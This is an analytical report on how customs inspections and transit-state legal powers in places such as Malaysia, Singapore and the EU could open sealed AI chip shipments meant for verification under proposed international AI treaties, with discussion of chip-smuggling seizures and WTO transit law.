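# Customs inspection and transit-state access as threats to sealed AI chip shipments

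## Why would AI chips travel under seal, and what is lost when a container is opened?

AI chips are processors designed mainly for training or running AI models. The largest models need thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking the chips. Inspectors would need to know that the chips leaving a factory are the same ones that arrive at a data centre on another continent. A tamper-evident seal on the container is a cheap way to get some of that assurance. But the container may pass through a transit state, a country that neither sends nor receives the goods, and customs officers there may be legally entitled to break the seal and look inside.

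No treaty of this kind is in force, so the rules for moving chips exist only in proposals, and the idea that shipments would be sealed is inferred from what those proposals ask for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty text article by article but leaves the technical annexes open. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they offer the text as an illustration for negotiators to rework.

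### What ships, and how

A finished AI chip fits in the palm of a hand, but it seldom reaches its user loose. Manufacturers mount it on a circuit board, companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build the boards into servers, and a customer may receive a whole rack of servers already wired together. NVIDIA's H100, which treaty drafters use as their unit of measurement, commonly comes eight to a server, and its GB200 NVL72 joins 72 newer chips in one rack. An inspector can count a tray of loose chips in minutes, but a rack is harder to check because it also holds cables, storage, network equipment and firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), any of which could conceal a change.

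According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, so most AI chips cross at least one border before anyone switches them on. Packaging and server assembly can add more crossings. These electronics are valuable for their weight, so they usually travel by air, with a truck at each end, though heavy racks can also go by sea. Freight aircraft stop at hub airports and containers change ships at transshipment ports, so a shipment can spend hours or days in a warehouse in a country it is only passing through.

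### Why gather the chips in monitored facilities?

The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. To check compliance, inspectors must know what the chips are doing, and today's chips cannot reliably report that to a suspicious foreign government. Scher and colleagues expect that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they think, the only feasible option short of destroying the existing stock is to put the chips in declared buildings where inspectors can watch them. Gathering the chips would also make it easier to disable those of a government that broke the agreement.

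*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier study from the same institute, takes a similar view. It proposes that inspectors count the chips in each data centre, then use cameras and controlled exits to make sure they stay there. Chips that inspectors lose track of are hard to find again because they look like any other computer from a distance, so the study emphasises tracking them from the factory onwards.

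Under the draft, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with monitoring added, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger facilities and their owners would use them remotely. Most of that traffic would be domestic. Cross-border traffic would come largely from new chips, which would be monitored from fabrication to installation. A country withdrawing from the agreement could add to it, since it would have to send its larger clusters abroad to an approved holder or make them permanently inoperable. Broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction, so a faulty server returning to a foreign factory for repair would presumably need the same treatment as a new one.

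### What the draft requires of a transfer

Under Article V, any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", which must be kept in a declared facility and monitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the threshold, so a third in the same building would exceed it.

The draft covers transfers of AI chips in a separate paragraph, where the 16-chip threshold does not apply, so read literally the rules cover even a single chip sent by mail. A Party must notify the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's verification body, at least 14 days before any planned transfer, domestic or international. The body must approve the transfer in advance, and inspectors must have the opportunity to observe it. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving Parties coordinate with the body on "routing,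 custody, and receipt". In an emergency, a Party may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, after which the body checks that the transfer happened as reported. Article VI eases the burden by presuming that the body will approve transfers between Parties, but it also presumes that the body will refuse transfers to anyone else.

The paragraph names a sender and a receiver. It does not mention the countries in between, and the remaining articles do not fill the gap:

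- The word "transit" occurs only in a promise to help whistleblowers travel safely.
- Parties must give inspectors timely access to transport hubs, but that duty belongs to the paragraph on each country's domestic consolidation. Even on a generous reading, letting an inspector into an airport does not stop a customs officer from opening a crate there.
- Article X forbids interference with "national technical means", which covers satellites and other remote sensing. A seal on a container is hardly that.
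- Article XI lets one Party complain about another and expect clarification within five days, by which time the officer has long since closed the doors.

It is also unclear whether a shipment that only passes through a non-Party counts as a transfer to it. The closest thing to a transit rule is the word "routing". The verification body could refuse to approve a route through a country it distrusts, but binding a transit state would require further clauses.

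The draft also does not require seals on shipments. It mentions them as a precedent, in a passage on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors rely on more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. For chips, its appendix on consolidation has international inspectors accompany all major transfers. That works for a lorry on a motorway, but much less well for a pallet in the hold of a freighter or a steady flow of new racks leaving several factories every week. If inspectors cannot keep every shipment in sight, seals are the obvious substitute.

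### What a seal proves

A typical container seal is a steel bolt or cable with a serial number, and anyone opening the doors has to cut it. An inspector records the number at dispatch. On arrival, a second inspector checks the number and looks for damage. If the number matches and the seal is undamaged, they have evidence that nobody opened the doors in transit.

A seal does not show what was in the container when the doors closed, so somebody has to verify the contents first. It covers only the doors and gives little evidence of whether someone has cut a panel out of the roof and welded it back. It also does not prevent tampering. Scher and Thiergart list tamper-evident seals and packaging among the measures that inspectors could use on chips, but note that these help to detect violators and need enforcement behind them.

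An intact seal makes it only probable that the doors stayed shut. When a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested 244 seals, a trained person with low-tech tools could defeat 90 percent of them in under three minutes each, and all of them in under 44 minutes each. The team still thought that a modest seal gives excellent security if people store, fit, record and inspect it properly, and that a sophisticated seal used carelessly can be worse than none.

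The owner of a seal matters as much as the seal's strength. A customs seal and a verification seal might look alike on the same container door, but they serve different parties. The customs seal is there to show a customs authority that goods under its control have stayed out of reach until it has collected its duties and made its checks. If a customs officer cuts the seal to examine the goods, fits a new one and records both numbers, the authority has lost nothing, because its own officer saw what happened. The verification seal serves inspectors who were not present. A new customs seal can show them that nobody entered the container after the officer left, but it gives them no evidence about what happened while the doors were open.

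*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chain of custody as a paper trail of who is responsible for a chip. If the chip goes missing, the latest holder is blamed, which gives every company a reason to take care, and random audits keep the register accurate. A customs opening need not break this trail, because the officer can sign for the container and then sign it back. Continuity of knowledge, a term from nuclear safeguards, is more demanding. It requires unbroken evidence that an item is still the one inspectors first verified and that nobody has altered it. A customs opening can therefore interrupt continuity of knowledge even when the chain of custody is complete.

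Belfield's incentive also applies better to companies than to governments. A distributor that loses track of chips can lose its supply, but it is much less obvious what a customs service would lose.

### What an opening puts in doubt

The simplest worry is that somebody took chips out. Counting the chips at the destination and checking each one against the list is a straightforward remedy, at least if they have unique identifiers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need to run continuously for about two years to reach the draft's prohibited level of training, while 100 would need 117 days. One missing server is therefore not a catastrophe, but small losses across many shipments could add up. There are also buyers for stolen chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

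A swap is harder to detect than a theft because the number of chips stays the same, so inspectors would have to rely on the chips' identifiers being genuine. Some AI chips, including the H100, hold a secret cryptographic key that could serve as proof of identity, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would keep the key safe from a determined state. Anyone who extracted it could make a different chip pass for the original. This seems far-fetched during a short customs stop, but less so if a state holds the shipment for weeks or has practised on chips of the same model.

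Alteration is probably the most troublesome case. Even if every chip is present and every number matches, someone may have changed the firmware, added a component or disabled a device meant to monitor use. The receiving country would worry about spying or sabotage by the transit state, while the verification body would worry that someone had weakened the monitoring hardware to the receiving country's advantage. To check, technicians would have to compare the equipment in detail with a trusted record of its original condition, which is slow and may be inconclusive.

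Customs inspections could also trigger some proposed safeguards. Scher and Thiergart discuss enclosures that would house a chip and a small supervising processor, and would destroy the chip on detecting interference. An officer could open a container's outer doors without triggering such an enclosure, but looking inside a server might destroy the chip.

Opening a container can also expose information. An examination could reveal the layout of a rack, the design of the monitoring devices or the destination of the goods. A new server holds no trained models, but equipment leaving a working data centre might still contain storage drives, whose contents could be extremely sensitive. The draft requires its information division to protect the secrets it learns, but it places no such duty on a transit state's customs service. A later inspection cannot establish that nobody took photographs, even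 if a recount shows that all the chips are there.

All of these doubts arise whether a thief or a customs officer cut the seal. A broken seal shows only that someone had access, so inspectors must rely on somebody's account of who it was and what they did. A lawful opening has the advantage that it should leave a record of the time, the place, the officer's name and perhaps the boxes examined. If a credible report records that the doors were open for twenty minutes and every crate stayed closed, few people will believe that a server was rebuilt.

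How much the report helps depends on whether the verification body trusts the state that wrote it, and these regimes start from distrust. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with the resources of a leading government, willing to spend perhaps billions of dollars on evading the rules. A government that wanted access to a shipment could have its customs service cut the seal openly during a routine examination, which would be far easier than forging a seal and would require no explanation. A dishonest recipient could also take advantage of the opening. If chips were found missing or a monitoring device failed months later, the recipient could blame the officers at the transit airport, and the verification body would struggle to prove otherwise.

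### When customs officers are the enforcers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies on customs inspection rather than treating it as a threat. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting large training runs by controlling access to chips. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, and a central registry would record its owner, its location and every transfer. National customs agencies would open and inspect shipments, check them against the registry and seize undeclared or blacklisted hardware. This part of the plan builds on existing powers, since governments already seize AI servers under their own laws.

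In that design, the container does not need to stay shut. The evidence is the match between the chip and its registry entry, and every inspection along the way is another chance to catch a smuggler. In a regime that depends on verification seals, each inspection along the way removes evidence that inspectors at the destination were counting on. The registry approach is better at finding undeclared chips, which a seal on an honest shipment does not help detect. It is weaker against alteration, since a chip with a valid identifier and altered firmware would pass at the border. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave that problem to later audits of the facilities where the chips end up, including checks on firmware.

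A workable agreement would probably need both inspections to catch smugglers and containers that stay sealed for verification. These conflict when a customs officer's instructions require opening a container that the verification body needs closed. Someone has to decide which shipments an officer may open, on what grounds and in whose presence. Scher and colleagues' draft does not settle this, which leaves it to the transit state's existing customs law.

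## Which powers let a transit state open a container, and how have they been used on AI chips?

A state has authority over the goods on its territory, called territorial jurisdiction, whoever owns them and wherever they are going. Local law therefore applies to a container that lands at an airport, even if it is never imported. It still applies when a shipper avoids import duty by leaving a server in an airport warehouse until the next flight.

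### Four ways to cross a country

Cargo is least exposed to inspection when an aircraft flies over a state without landing. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty of civil aviation, gives each state sovereignty over its airspace, and a state can order an aircraft to land in some circumstances. But the convention's right to search foreign aircraft applies on landing and departure, and in practice cargo is not opened in flight. Ships have a similar privilege called innocent passage, the right to sail through another country's coastal waters as long as they do not threaten its peace or security.

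Cargo is more exposed once the aircraft lands. It may stay on board while the crew refuels, move to another aircraft (transshipment), or wait in a free zone, where goods are exempt from import duty but usually remain subject to the state's enforcement powers. Malaysia's and Singapore's export-control laws both make these distinctions but define them slightly differently. The table compares the definitions in the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Strategic Trade Act, with those in the Parliament of Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002). A through waybill is a single transport document for the whole journey to a destination beyond the transit state.

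| What the cargo does | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses on a foreign aircraft or ship without stopping | Not transit | Not transit |
| Stops, but stays on board | Probably transit | Transit |
| Changes aircraft or ship on a through waybill | Transshipment, and also transit | Transshipment |
| Waits in a free zone | Export controls still apply | Export controls still apply |

Singapore's Act treats an aircraft as passing through only if it does not stop, except in distress, so a fuel stop brings the chips under the Act. Malaysia exempts passage "in accordance with international law", which leaves it somewhat unclear whether a fuel stop is exempt. Both exemptions cover only foreign aircraft and ships so, read literally, a freighter registered in Malaysia could be bringing chips in transit just by flying over the country, although it is hard to see how officers would enforce that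 before it landed.

### Grounds for opening a container

An officer who wants to look inside usually has several laws to choose from:

- **Customs control.** Officers check that goods match their papers and that nobody is evading duty or smuggling. In many countries they need no particular suspicion.
- **Export control.** Governments require permits for goods with military uses, and many extend the requirement to goods that only pass through.
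- **Aviation security.** Screeners look for explosives before cargo flies. They normally start with X-rays, but a rack of servers is dense, and if the image is unclear somebody may have to open the crate.
- **Sanctions.** UN Security Council Resolution 2270 (2016), for example, obliges states to inspect all North Korean cargo crossing their territory, including in free zones.
- **A court order.** A magistrate can issue a search warrant, and a judge can detain cargo at the request of a creditor.

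A transit state can also open a container for aviation security, a reason that is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with chips or trade. In October 2010 officials intercepted two bombs hidden in printer cartridges on their way from Yemen to Chicago, one at East Midlands Airport in England and the other in Dubai. Both packages were in transit, and the first search at East Midlands missed the device. After this case, no government is likely to promise that it will never open a box of electronics before loading it onto an aircraft.

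### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has the clearest record of using these powers on AI chips in transit. Until July 2025, the chips were not on its list of strategic items, which always need a permit. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported that on 14 July the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that exports, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips from the United States would need a permit, effective immediately. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the measure to concern that traders were using Malaysia as a transshipment hub to get around American export controls.

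The ministry did this through section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), anyone who knows or reasonably suspects such a use must notify the ministry at least 30 days before moving the chips. That rule alone would cover rather few shipments, but in the accompanying *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, MITI tells companies to submit an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical specification or they cannot tell whether it does. Officials then decide whether the product needs a permit, so in practice even a company with an innocent shipment of AI servers has to ask.

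The specification rests on a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects that each one counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip qualifies at a score of 4,800, which corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips with a score as low as 1,600 can also qualify if their performance per unit of silicon area is high enough. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of nearly 16,000, well above the threshold. The directive also covers computers that contain qualifying chips, including servers.

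The ministry's announcement referred to US-origin chips, but the directive's text is not limited to them. A Chinese or European accelerator with the same performance would fall within its technical categories. The difference could matter under a treaty that covered AI chips from every manufacturer.

The procedure would also fit awkwardly with the 14 days' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft, because a shipment through Kuala Lumpur would need its Malaysian paperwork at least 16 days before its treaty paperwork. The directive calls for a re-export licence from the country of origin and a product classification from the manufacturer, so another government's refusal could hold up the permit. Companies with an approved compliance programme can apply for permits covering several shipments, which would help a regular supplier.

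On MITI's form, applicants also disclose the chip model, quantity, end user, carrier, expected dates and, if available, the tracking number. The transit state would know weeks in advance which consignment held the chips and roughly when it would land. An honest sender cannot avoid disclosing this, and it would be very useful to a government planning covert access.

### What Malaysian officers may do to a container

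Senior customs officers in Malaysia's free zones can have a container opened without suspecting anyone of export-control violations. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2019* (2019) gives them "full and free access" at all times to any premises where somebody carries on business. They may examine goods, take samples and have any container opened, and may open it by force if they cannot get access.

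Two other statutes overlap with this power. Malaysia's *Customs Act 1967* lets officers open any package being imported or exported, and seize goods on reasonable suspicion of an offence. Under the Strategic Trade Act, an officer may enter a warehouse or an aircraft without a warrant if waiting for one would endanger the investigation. Officers may also break open a locked box on an aircraft if someone withholds the key, and recall an aircraft that has already left.

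Some provisions of the Strategic Trade Act would be particularly troublesome for a sealed AI shipment. An officer conducting a search is entitled to computerised data, including any passwords and decryption codes needed to understand it. An officer could try to use this power, which was presumably written with a suspect's business records in mind, on storage drives from a working data centre or on a monitoring device whose value depends on its key staying secret. Obstructing an officer is an offence, so an international inspector travelling with the cargo could not lawfully block the search.

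The officer must give the owner a signed list of whatever he seizes, which would help the verification body reconstruct events. But the goods are forfeit if nobody prosecutes or files a written claim within a calendar month. The authorities may also dispose of seized goods before any trial if they first inventory and photograph them. The photographs would preserve evidence for a Malaysian court, but they would also record equipment that the treaty's parties might want to keep confidential.

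Under the Parliament of Malaysia's *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2020* (2020), customs officers may seal seized goods in place if moving them is impractical. Anyone who breaks that seal without authority can face five years in prison. The Act gives no comparable protection to a verification seal, so an officer could lawfully cut the inspectors' seal and replace it with a customs seal, which the inspectors would commit a crime by breaking without authority.

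A permit reduces the risk of seizure but does not remove the power to search. The authorities can revoke the permit on grounds of national interest or national security, and the minister's judgment on those grounds cannot be challenged in court. The minister may also exempt people or activities from the Act by regulation, so Malaysia could relax its export controls for treaty shipments without passing a new Act. Officers would still have their powers under the customs and free-zone laws.

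Carriers are unlikely to resist a customs officer who wants to open a container under somebody else's seal, because they could face large penalties under the notification rule. According to MITI, an individual who knowingly violates the rule faces up to 10 years in prison or a fine of up to RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million). The maximums are half as large for people and companies that did not know they were violating it.

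### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the free zone at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipment's papers described them as "computer components". Officials valued the servers at RM52.9 million and believed they were bound for another Asian country, which would have required a permit. Customs confiscated them and called in a Malaysian company that had helped with the shipment.

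Officers made a second large seizure on 15 October. They inspected a warehouse in the free zone at about 11:30 a.m. and found 30 servers, which had arrived under one air waybill as electronic components (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026). These servers too came from one Asian country and were going to another without a permit (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Officials withheld the names of both countries because the investigation was still open.

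Customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate it suspects of five attempts to smuggle goods worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures alone come to RM102.4 million, so the other three cases were probably much smaller. The October servers were worth about RM1.65 million each, against RM735,000 in June, which suggests newer chips or more of them per server. Officials have not identified the model.

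These quantities are too large for a treaty's verification body to ignore. At 2025 prices, the October consignment's value of $12.2 million would buy roughly 390 H100s, ignoring the cost of the rest of the server. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 390 H100s could reach the draft's prohibited level of training in about a month.

A verification body also could not easily have recovered continuity of knowledge. The state held the servers for three weeks before customs announced the June seizure, and for 13 days before it announced the October one. At the June press conference, officers showed reporters a pallet of the servers. This is ordinary publicity for a customs service, but a verification body would have to ask who else had handled the equipment beforehand.

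The same press conference also covered a seizure on 10 June, when officers found 4,760 cartridges of vape liquid laced with methamphetamine hidden in the casings of central processing units. After such a find, officers who open a crate of servers may want to open the casings as well as count the servers.

These cases are good evidence that Malaysia has the power to open AI shipments in its free zone and is willing to use it. They are much weaker evidence about openly declared shipments, such as treaty cargo. Customs alleges that the senders lied about the contents and had no permit, and treaty cargo should have neither problem. The allegations also remain unproven, and Popular AI notes that there had been no arrests by the October briefing.

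An accurate declaration would remove one reason for suspicion, but officers would also learn from it which pallet holds several million dollars' worth of chips. The ministry's list of red flags includes goods entering a free zone with an unclear onward destination, and unusually large numbers of chips for a data centre without a clear purpose. Treaty paperwork could address both. Declared cargo would therefore probably fare better than the seized servers, though an officer may still want to check that a shipment declared as 30 servers doesn't contain 35.

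Malaysia treats the rule, at least formally, as a security measure rather than a temporary favour to the United States. The World Trade Organization's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records that Malaysia notified it of the rule in July 2026 under the security exception in trade law.

### Singapore

Like Malaysia, Singapore lets officers search its free trade zones. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act expressly grants this power, which overrides the separate law on free trade zones. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* confirms that officers physically inspect suspicious cargo there.

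Singapore's export-control law attaches more conditions to a search of premises than Malaysia's free-zone law does. An officer normally needs a warrant from a magistrate, who must have reasonable cause to believe that evidence of an offence is inside. A senior officer can search without a warrant if delay would probably let someone remove the evidence, and officers can probably often argue this when cargo is due to fly out within hours. Officers may board and search an aircraft without a warrant, hold it on the ground and use reasonable force to get at its contents. They must give the owner written notice of any seizure, with the grounds, unless the owner or the owner's agent is present. These limits apply only to powers under the export-control law, and customs or security officers may have other grounds for opening the same container.

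The documents a shipper must file depend on how Singapore classifies the goods. Uncontrolled air cargo that changes planes within one free zone on a through waybill needs no customs documents, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's notice *GEN 1.4 Entry, Transit and Departure of Cargo* (2025). For strategic goods, traders must apply for a transshipment permit at least five working days before loading, as Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025* explains. Less sensitive strategic goods need the permit only if they stay in the free zone for more than 21 days after arriving by air, or 45 days by sea. A missed connection would rarely delay a shipment that long, though a dispute over a broken seal might.

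Singapore's Act also has a confidentiality rule, while the draft AI agreement imposes no similar rule on transit states. Officials may not publish or pass on information that traders give them under the Act, except for certain investigations and prosecutions, including some foreign ones. The rule protects what the shipper writes on a form, but it is less clear whether it covers what an officer sees inside the crate.

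Singapore's best-known chip case began after the servers had left the country. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained NVIDIA chips. The law minister valued the servers at about $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia. The Straits Times has since reported charges against a fourth executive. The case shows that Singapore will investigate the trade in AI servers, but we can infer little from it about how readily its officers would open a server shipment in transit.

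### Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates

Hong Kong's Import and Export Ordinance gives customs officers wide powers to search ships, aircraft and vehicles. Strategic goods need a licence if they change aircraft there, but those that stay on board need one only if they are on a shorter list of the most sensitive items. Hong Kong enforces UN sanctions but not other countries' unilateral sanctions, so an American restriction on a chip would not by itself give customs officers grounds to stop a shipment.

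A verification body might worry more about who controls the customs officers. Hong Kong has its own customs service but is part of China. Under an agreement between the United States and China, one of the two main parties would therefore have had control of any container opened in Hong Kong, even if the airport looked like a neutral stop on the routing plan.

The United Arab Emirates is a major hub between Asia and Europe and is buying large numbers of AI chips for itself. Its Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021, on goods subject to non-proliferation controls, covers transit, transshipment and the free zones. In 2009 the UAE seized North Korean weapons under UN sanctions while they were in transit to Iran on the ship *ANL Australia*. As in Kuala Lumpur, the cargo was falsely declared, in this case as oil-drilling equipment. Since the UAE would be a large chip owner itself, it might also have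 a commercial or strategic interest in what other countries' racks contained.

### The United States, and chips bound for China

American export controls apply to everything physically in the United States, including foreign goods in a foreign-trade zone or passing through from one foreign country to another. At the border, customs officers can carry out routine searches of cargo without a warrant or suspicion. A Taiwanese server on its way to Brazil through Miami is therefore subject to both export controls and search, even if no American company is involved in the sale.

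Most of the American chip cases concern exports rather than transit. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a company in El Monte, California, to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that the Operation Gatekeeper investigation had led to the seizure of more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash. According to prosecutors, workers in an American warehouse had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand, so a label is poor evidence of a chip's identity.

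US authorities have also done something much closer to what treaty inspectors would fear. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had secretly placed location trackers in the packaging of some AI server shipments, and inside the servers in others, to catch diversions to China. The trackers were for law enforcement and may have been harmless to the chips, but a state with lawful access to sealed equipment had added a component without telling the recipient. A government that found a tracker in a treaty shipment could hardly be sure that it only reported a location.

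In January 2026 the United States also made itself a compulsory stop for some chips. A Commerce Department rule allowed case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips such as NVIDIA's H200, if an independent US laboratory tested them first. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they would have to cross the Pacific for testing and then cross back. Because the laboratory must open the packages to test the chips, a seal fitted in Taiwan would be useless for the return leg, and inspectors would have to verify the chips again and reseal them after the test.

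Reuters reported the same week that Chinese customs had told its agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, although Beijing reportedly approved some purchases later in the month. China was the destination, so it was not using transit powers. But a shipment with an American licence and a clean test result could still have been stuck outside a Chinese port. A treaty shipment delayed this way would spend unplanned time in a warehouse, possibly in a third country.

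### The European Union

Goods entering the European Union come under customs supervision from the moment they arrive, including goods that will leave again. Supervision also covers the EU's free zones. The Union Customs Code lets national customs authorities examine goods and take samples. The rules are common to all member states, but each country has its own customs service, so a verification body would deal with Dutch officers in Amsterdam and German officers in Frankfurt.

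Unlike Malaysia, the EU does not automatically require a permit for listed goods in transit. Under its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, a member state may prohibit a particular transit if the goods are or may be intended for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, or military use in a country under an arms embargo. It can also require a permit in an individual case. An ordinary AI chip shipment therefore involves less paperwork than in Malaysia, but the sender may have no permit to show when an officer becomes suspicious, and may learn of the problem only after the container has landed.

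### How many treaty shipments would officers open?

The Malaysian cases show how many seizures occurred but not how many AI servers passed through the airport undisturbed, so they can't be used to calculate a seizure rate. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in 2016 that American customs scanned about 5 percent of arriving sea containers with X-rays or gamma rays. That figure is only a rough guide, because officers presumably open fewer containers than they scan, and imports by sea may be a poor model for air cargo in transit.

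Suppose, for illustration, that each shipment makes two stops and that officers at each stop have a 2 percent chance of opening it. The chance that it gets through both unopened is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent, so officers would open about 4 percent of shipments, or roughly 20 in 500. Even in a programme of 50 shipments, the chance of at least one opening would be about 87 percent. On these numbers, the verification body would need a routine procedure for lawful openings and could not treat each one as a crisis.

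The calculation assumes that inspections at each stop are independent and that every shipment faces the same odds. Neither assumption holds, because customs services choose cargo by its contents, value, route and sender, and share warnings with each other. A shipment that looks interesting in Kuala Lumpur will probably look interesting in Dubai for the same reasons.

Suppose that officers target the same tenth of all cargo at each stop, opening 20 percent of that tenth and nothing else. The average is still 2 percent per stop. The share of all cargo opened at least once over two stops falls slightly, to 3.6 percent, because officers open more shipments twice. But a shipment in the targeted tenth has a 36 percent chance of being opened. If AI chips were always in that group, officers would open about 180 of 500 treaty shipments. If transit states instead agreed to treat the chips as low-risk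 and opened only 0.2 percent of shipments at each stop, officers would open about two of the 500.

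## How far does international trade law restrain a transit state?

Nearly every state on a likely chip route belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise free passage to goods that are only crossing their territory. This promise limits delays, charges and discrimination, but it does not stop customs officers from opening a container for a reasonable purpose.

### Which shipments count as transit?

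About forty states negotiated the League of Nations' *Convention and Statute on Freedom of Transit* (1921) in Barcelona, when Europe's new borders cut across old railway lines. They agreed to facilitate transit by rail and waterway, regardless of the goods' origin, destination or ownership. But the same treaty let a state refuse goods whose import it banned on grounds of public health or security, and take "reasonable precautions" to check that goods were really in transit.

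The Statute gives little protection to chips that travel by air, but its definition of transit survives in Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules now bind every WTO member. Taiwan and Hong Kong are members in their own right. Taiwan's membership is useful for a chip agreement because Taiwan makes most of the chips and is excluded from many other treaties.

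The WTO's *Article V Freedom of Transit*, a guide to the article and its drafting, shows that the article applies broadly. Goods remain in transit if they change vehicles, wait in a warehouse or get split into smaller loads, as long as the journey begins and ends outside the country. Article V covers goods carried by air, though not the operation of the aircraft. A pallet of servers that flies from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, waits two days and leaves on another aircraft for Frankfurt is in transit through Malaysia throughout. The drafters also agreed that taking bulky goods apart to make them easier to transport does not end transit, which would presumably help a sender who ships a rack in pieces.

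Negotiators could not agree about goods sent into a customs warehouse with no final destination, and dropped the question. A distributor who leaves servers in a free zone while looking for a buyer may therefore have no right to free transit. Treaty shipments should avoid this problem, since the verification body would have approved the recipient in advance.

Article V of the GATT lets a state require goods in transit to go through the proper customs house, but the state must not impose unnecessary delays or restrictions, and its regulations must be reasonable. The protection against delay does not apply when someone has broken customs law, so the owners of servers declared as "computer components" could hardly rely on it. The WTO secretariat's note *Article V of GATT 1994* (2005) adds that the duty to allow transit covers only the routes "most convenient for international transit", so a sender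 cannot insist on a particular airport because its officers are known to be lenient.

A transit state also may not distinguish between goods by their origin, destination, ownership, or places of departure, entry and exit. This list does not include the type of goods, so a rule that officers open every AI server would probably comply with this restriction, while a rule that they open only servers bound for China would not. Malaysia's permit requirement falls between the two, because the announcement singled out US-origin chips but the directive does not.

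### How burdensome may a customs check be?

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, goes into more detail, although developing countries could choose later starting dates for some of its duties. The WTO's *Article 11* reproduces its transit rules, of which four matter most here:

- Customs controls may be no more burdensome than necessary to identify the goods and ensure that transit requirements are met.
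- Once customs officers have authorised goods to proceed, the goods must not face unnecessary delays or restrictions until their transit through the country ends.
- A state may require a customs escort only when the risk is high, or when financial guarantees cannot ensure compliance with customs law.
- A state may not apply its own technical standards to goods in transit, so officers cannot open a server just to check that it meets local product rules.

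An officer who opens a crate is identifying the goods. A sender could argue that an X-ray would have been enough, and might win if the image was clear and the weight matched the papers. The argument is weaker if the crate holds a dense rack or the officer wants to count the servers.

It is also unclear what counts as a burden. Trade lawyers usually think of time, money and paperwork. If an officer opens a container for twenty minutes and it still makes its flight, the trader is barely affected, but the verification body no longer has evidence that nobody touched the chips. A government could ask a WTO panel to count that loss as a burden, but the treaty text doesn't require the panel to agree.

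Some official guidance describes stronger protection for traders than the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement provides. The International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement*, written to help governments apply the rules, includes a checklist stating that authorised goods face no further customs inspections until their transit ends. The World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services, similarly describes the agreement as prohibiting restrictive inspections except at the offices of departure and destination. But the agreement's rule prohibits *unnecessary* delays and restrictions, and does not mention inspections.

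Even the generous reading would be of limited use to a chip shipment. The protection would apply between the customs office where goods enter a country and the one where they leave. That helps a lorry crossing Poland, but at a hub airport both offices may be in the same cargo terminal, so the protected stretch would be very short.

The rule on escorts could make things worse for a sealed shipment, because an officer can ride with a container without breaking its seal, while opening it would break the seal. The agreement restricts escorts by name, which makes sense because they are slow and expensive, but it restricts openings only through the general test of burden. A sender who would rather pay for an escort could presumably volunteer for one.

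### Foreign seals under the Revised Kyoto Convention

The Revised Kyoto Convention, the WCO's treaty on customs procedures, has been in force since 2006 and deals with seals directly. The transit chapter of its *Specific Annex E* requires customs services to allow goods to travel from an office of entry to an office of exit. Customs may prescribe a route or require an escort only when they consider it indispensable.

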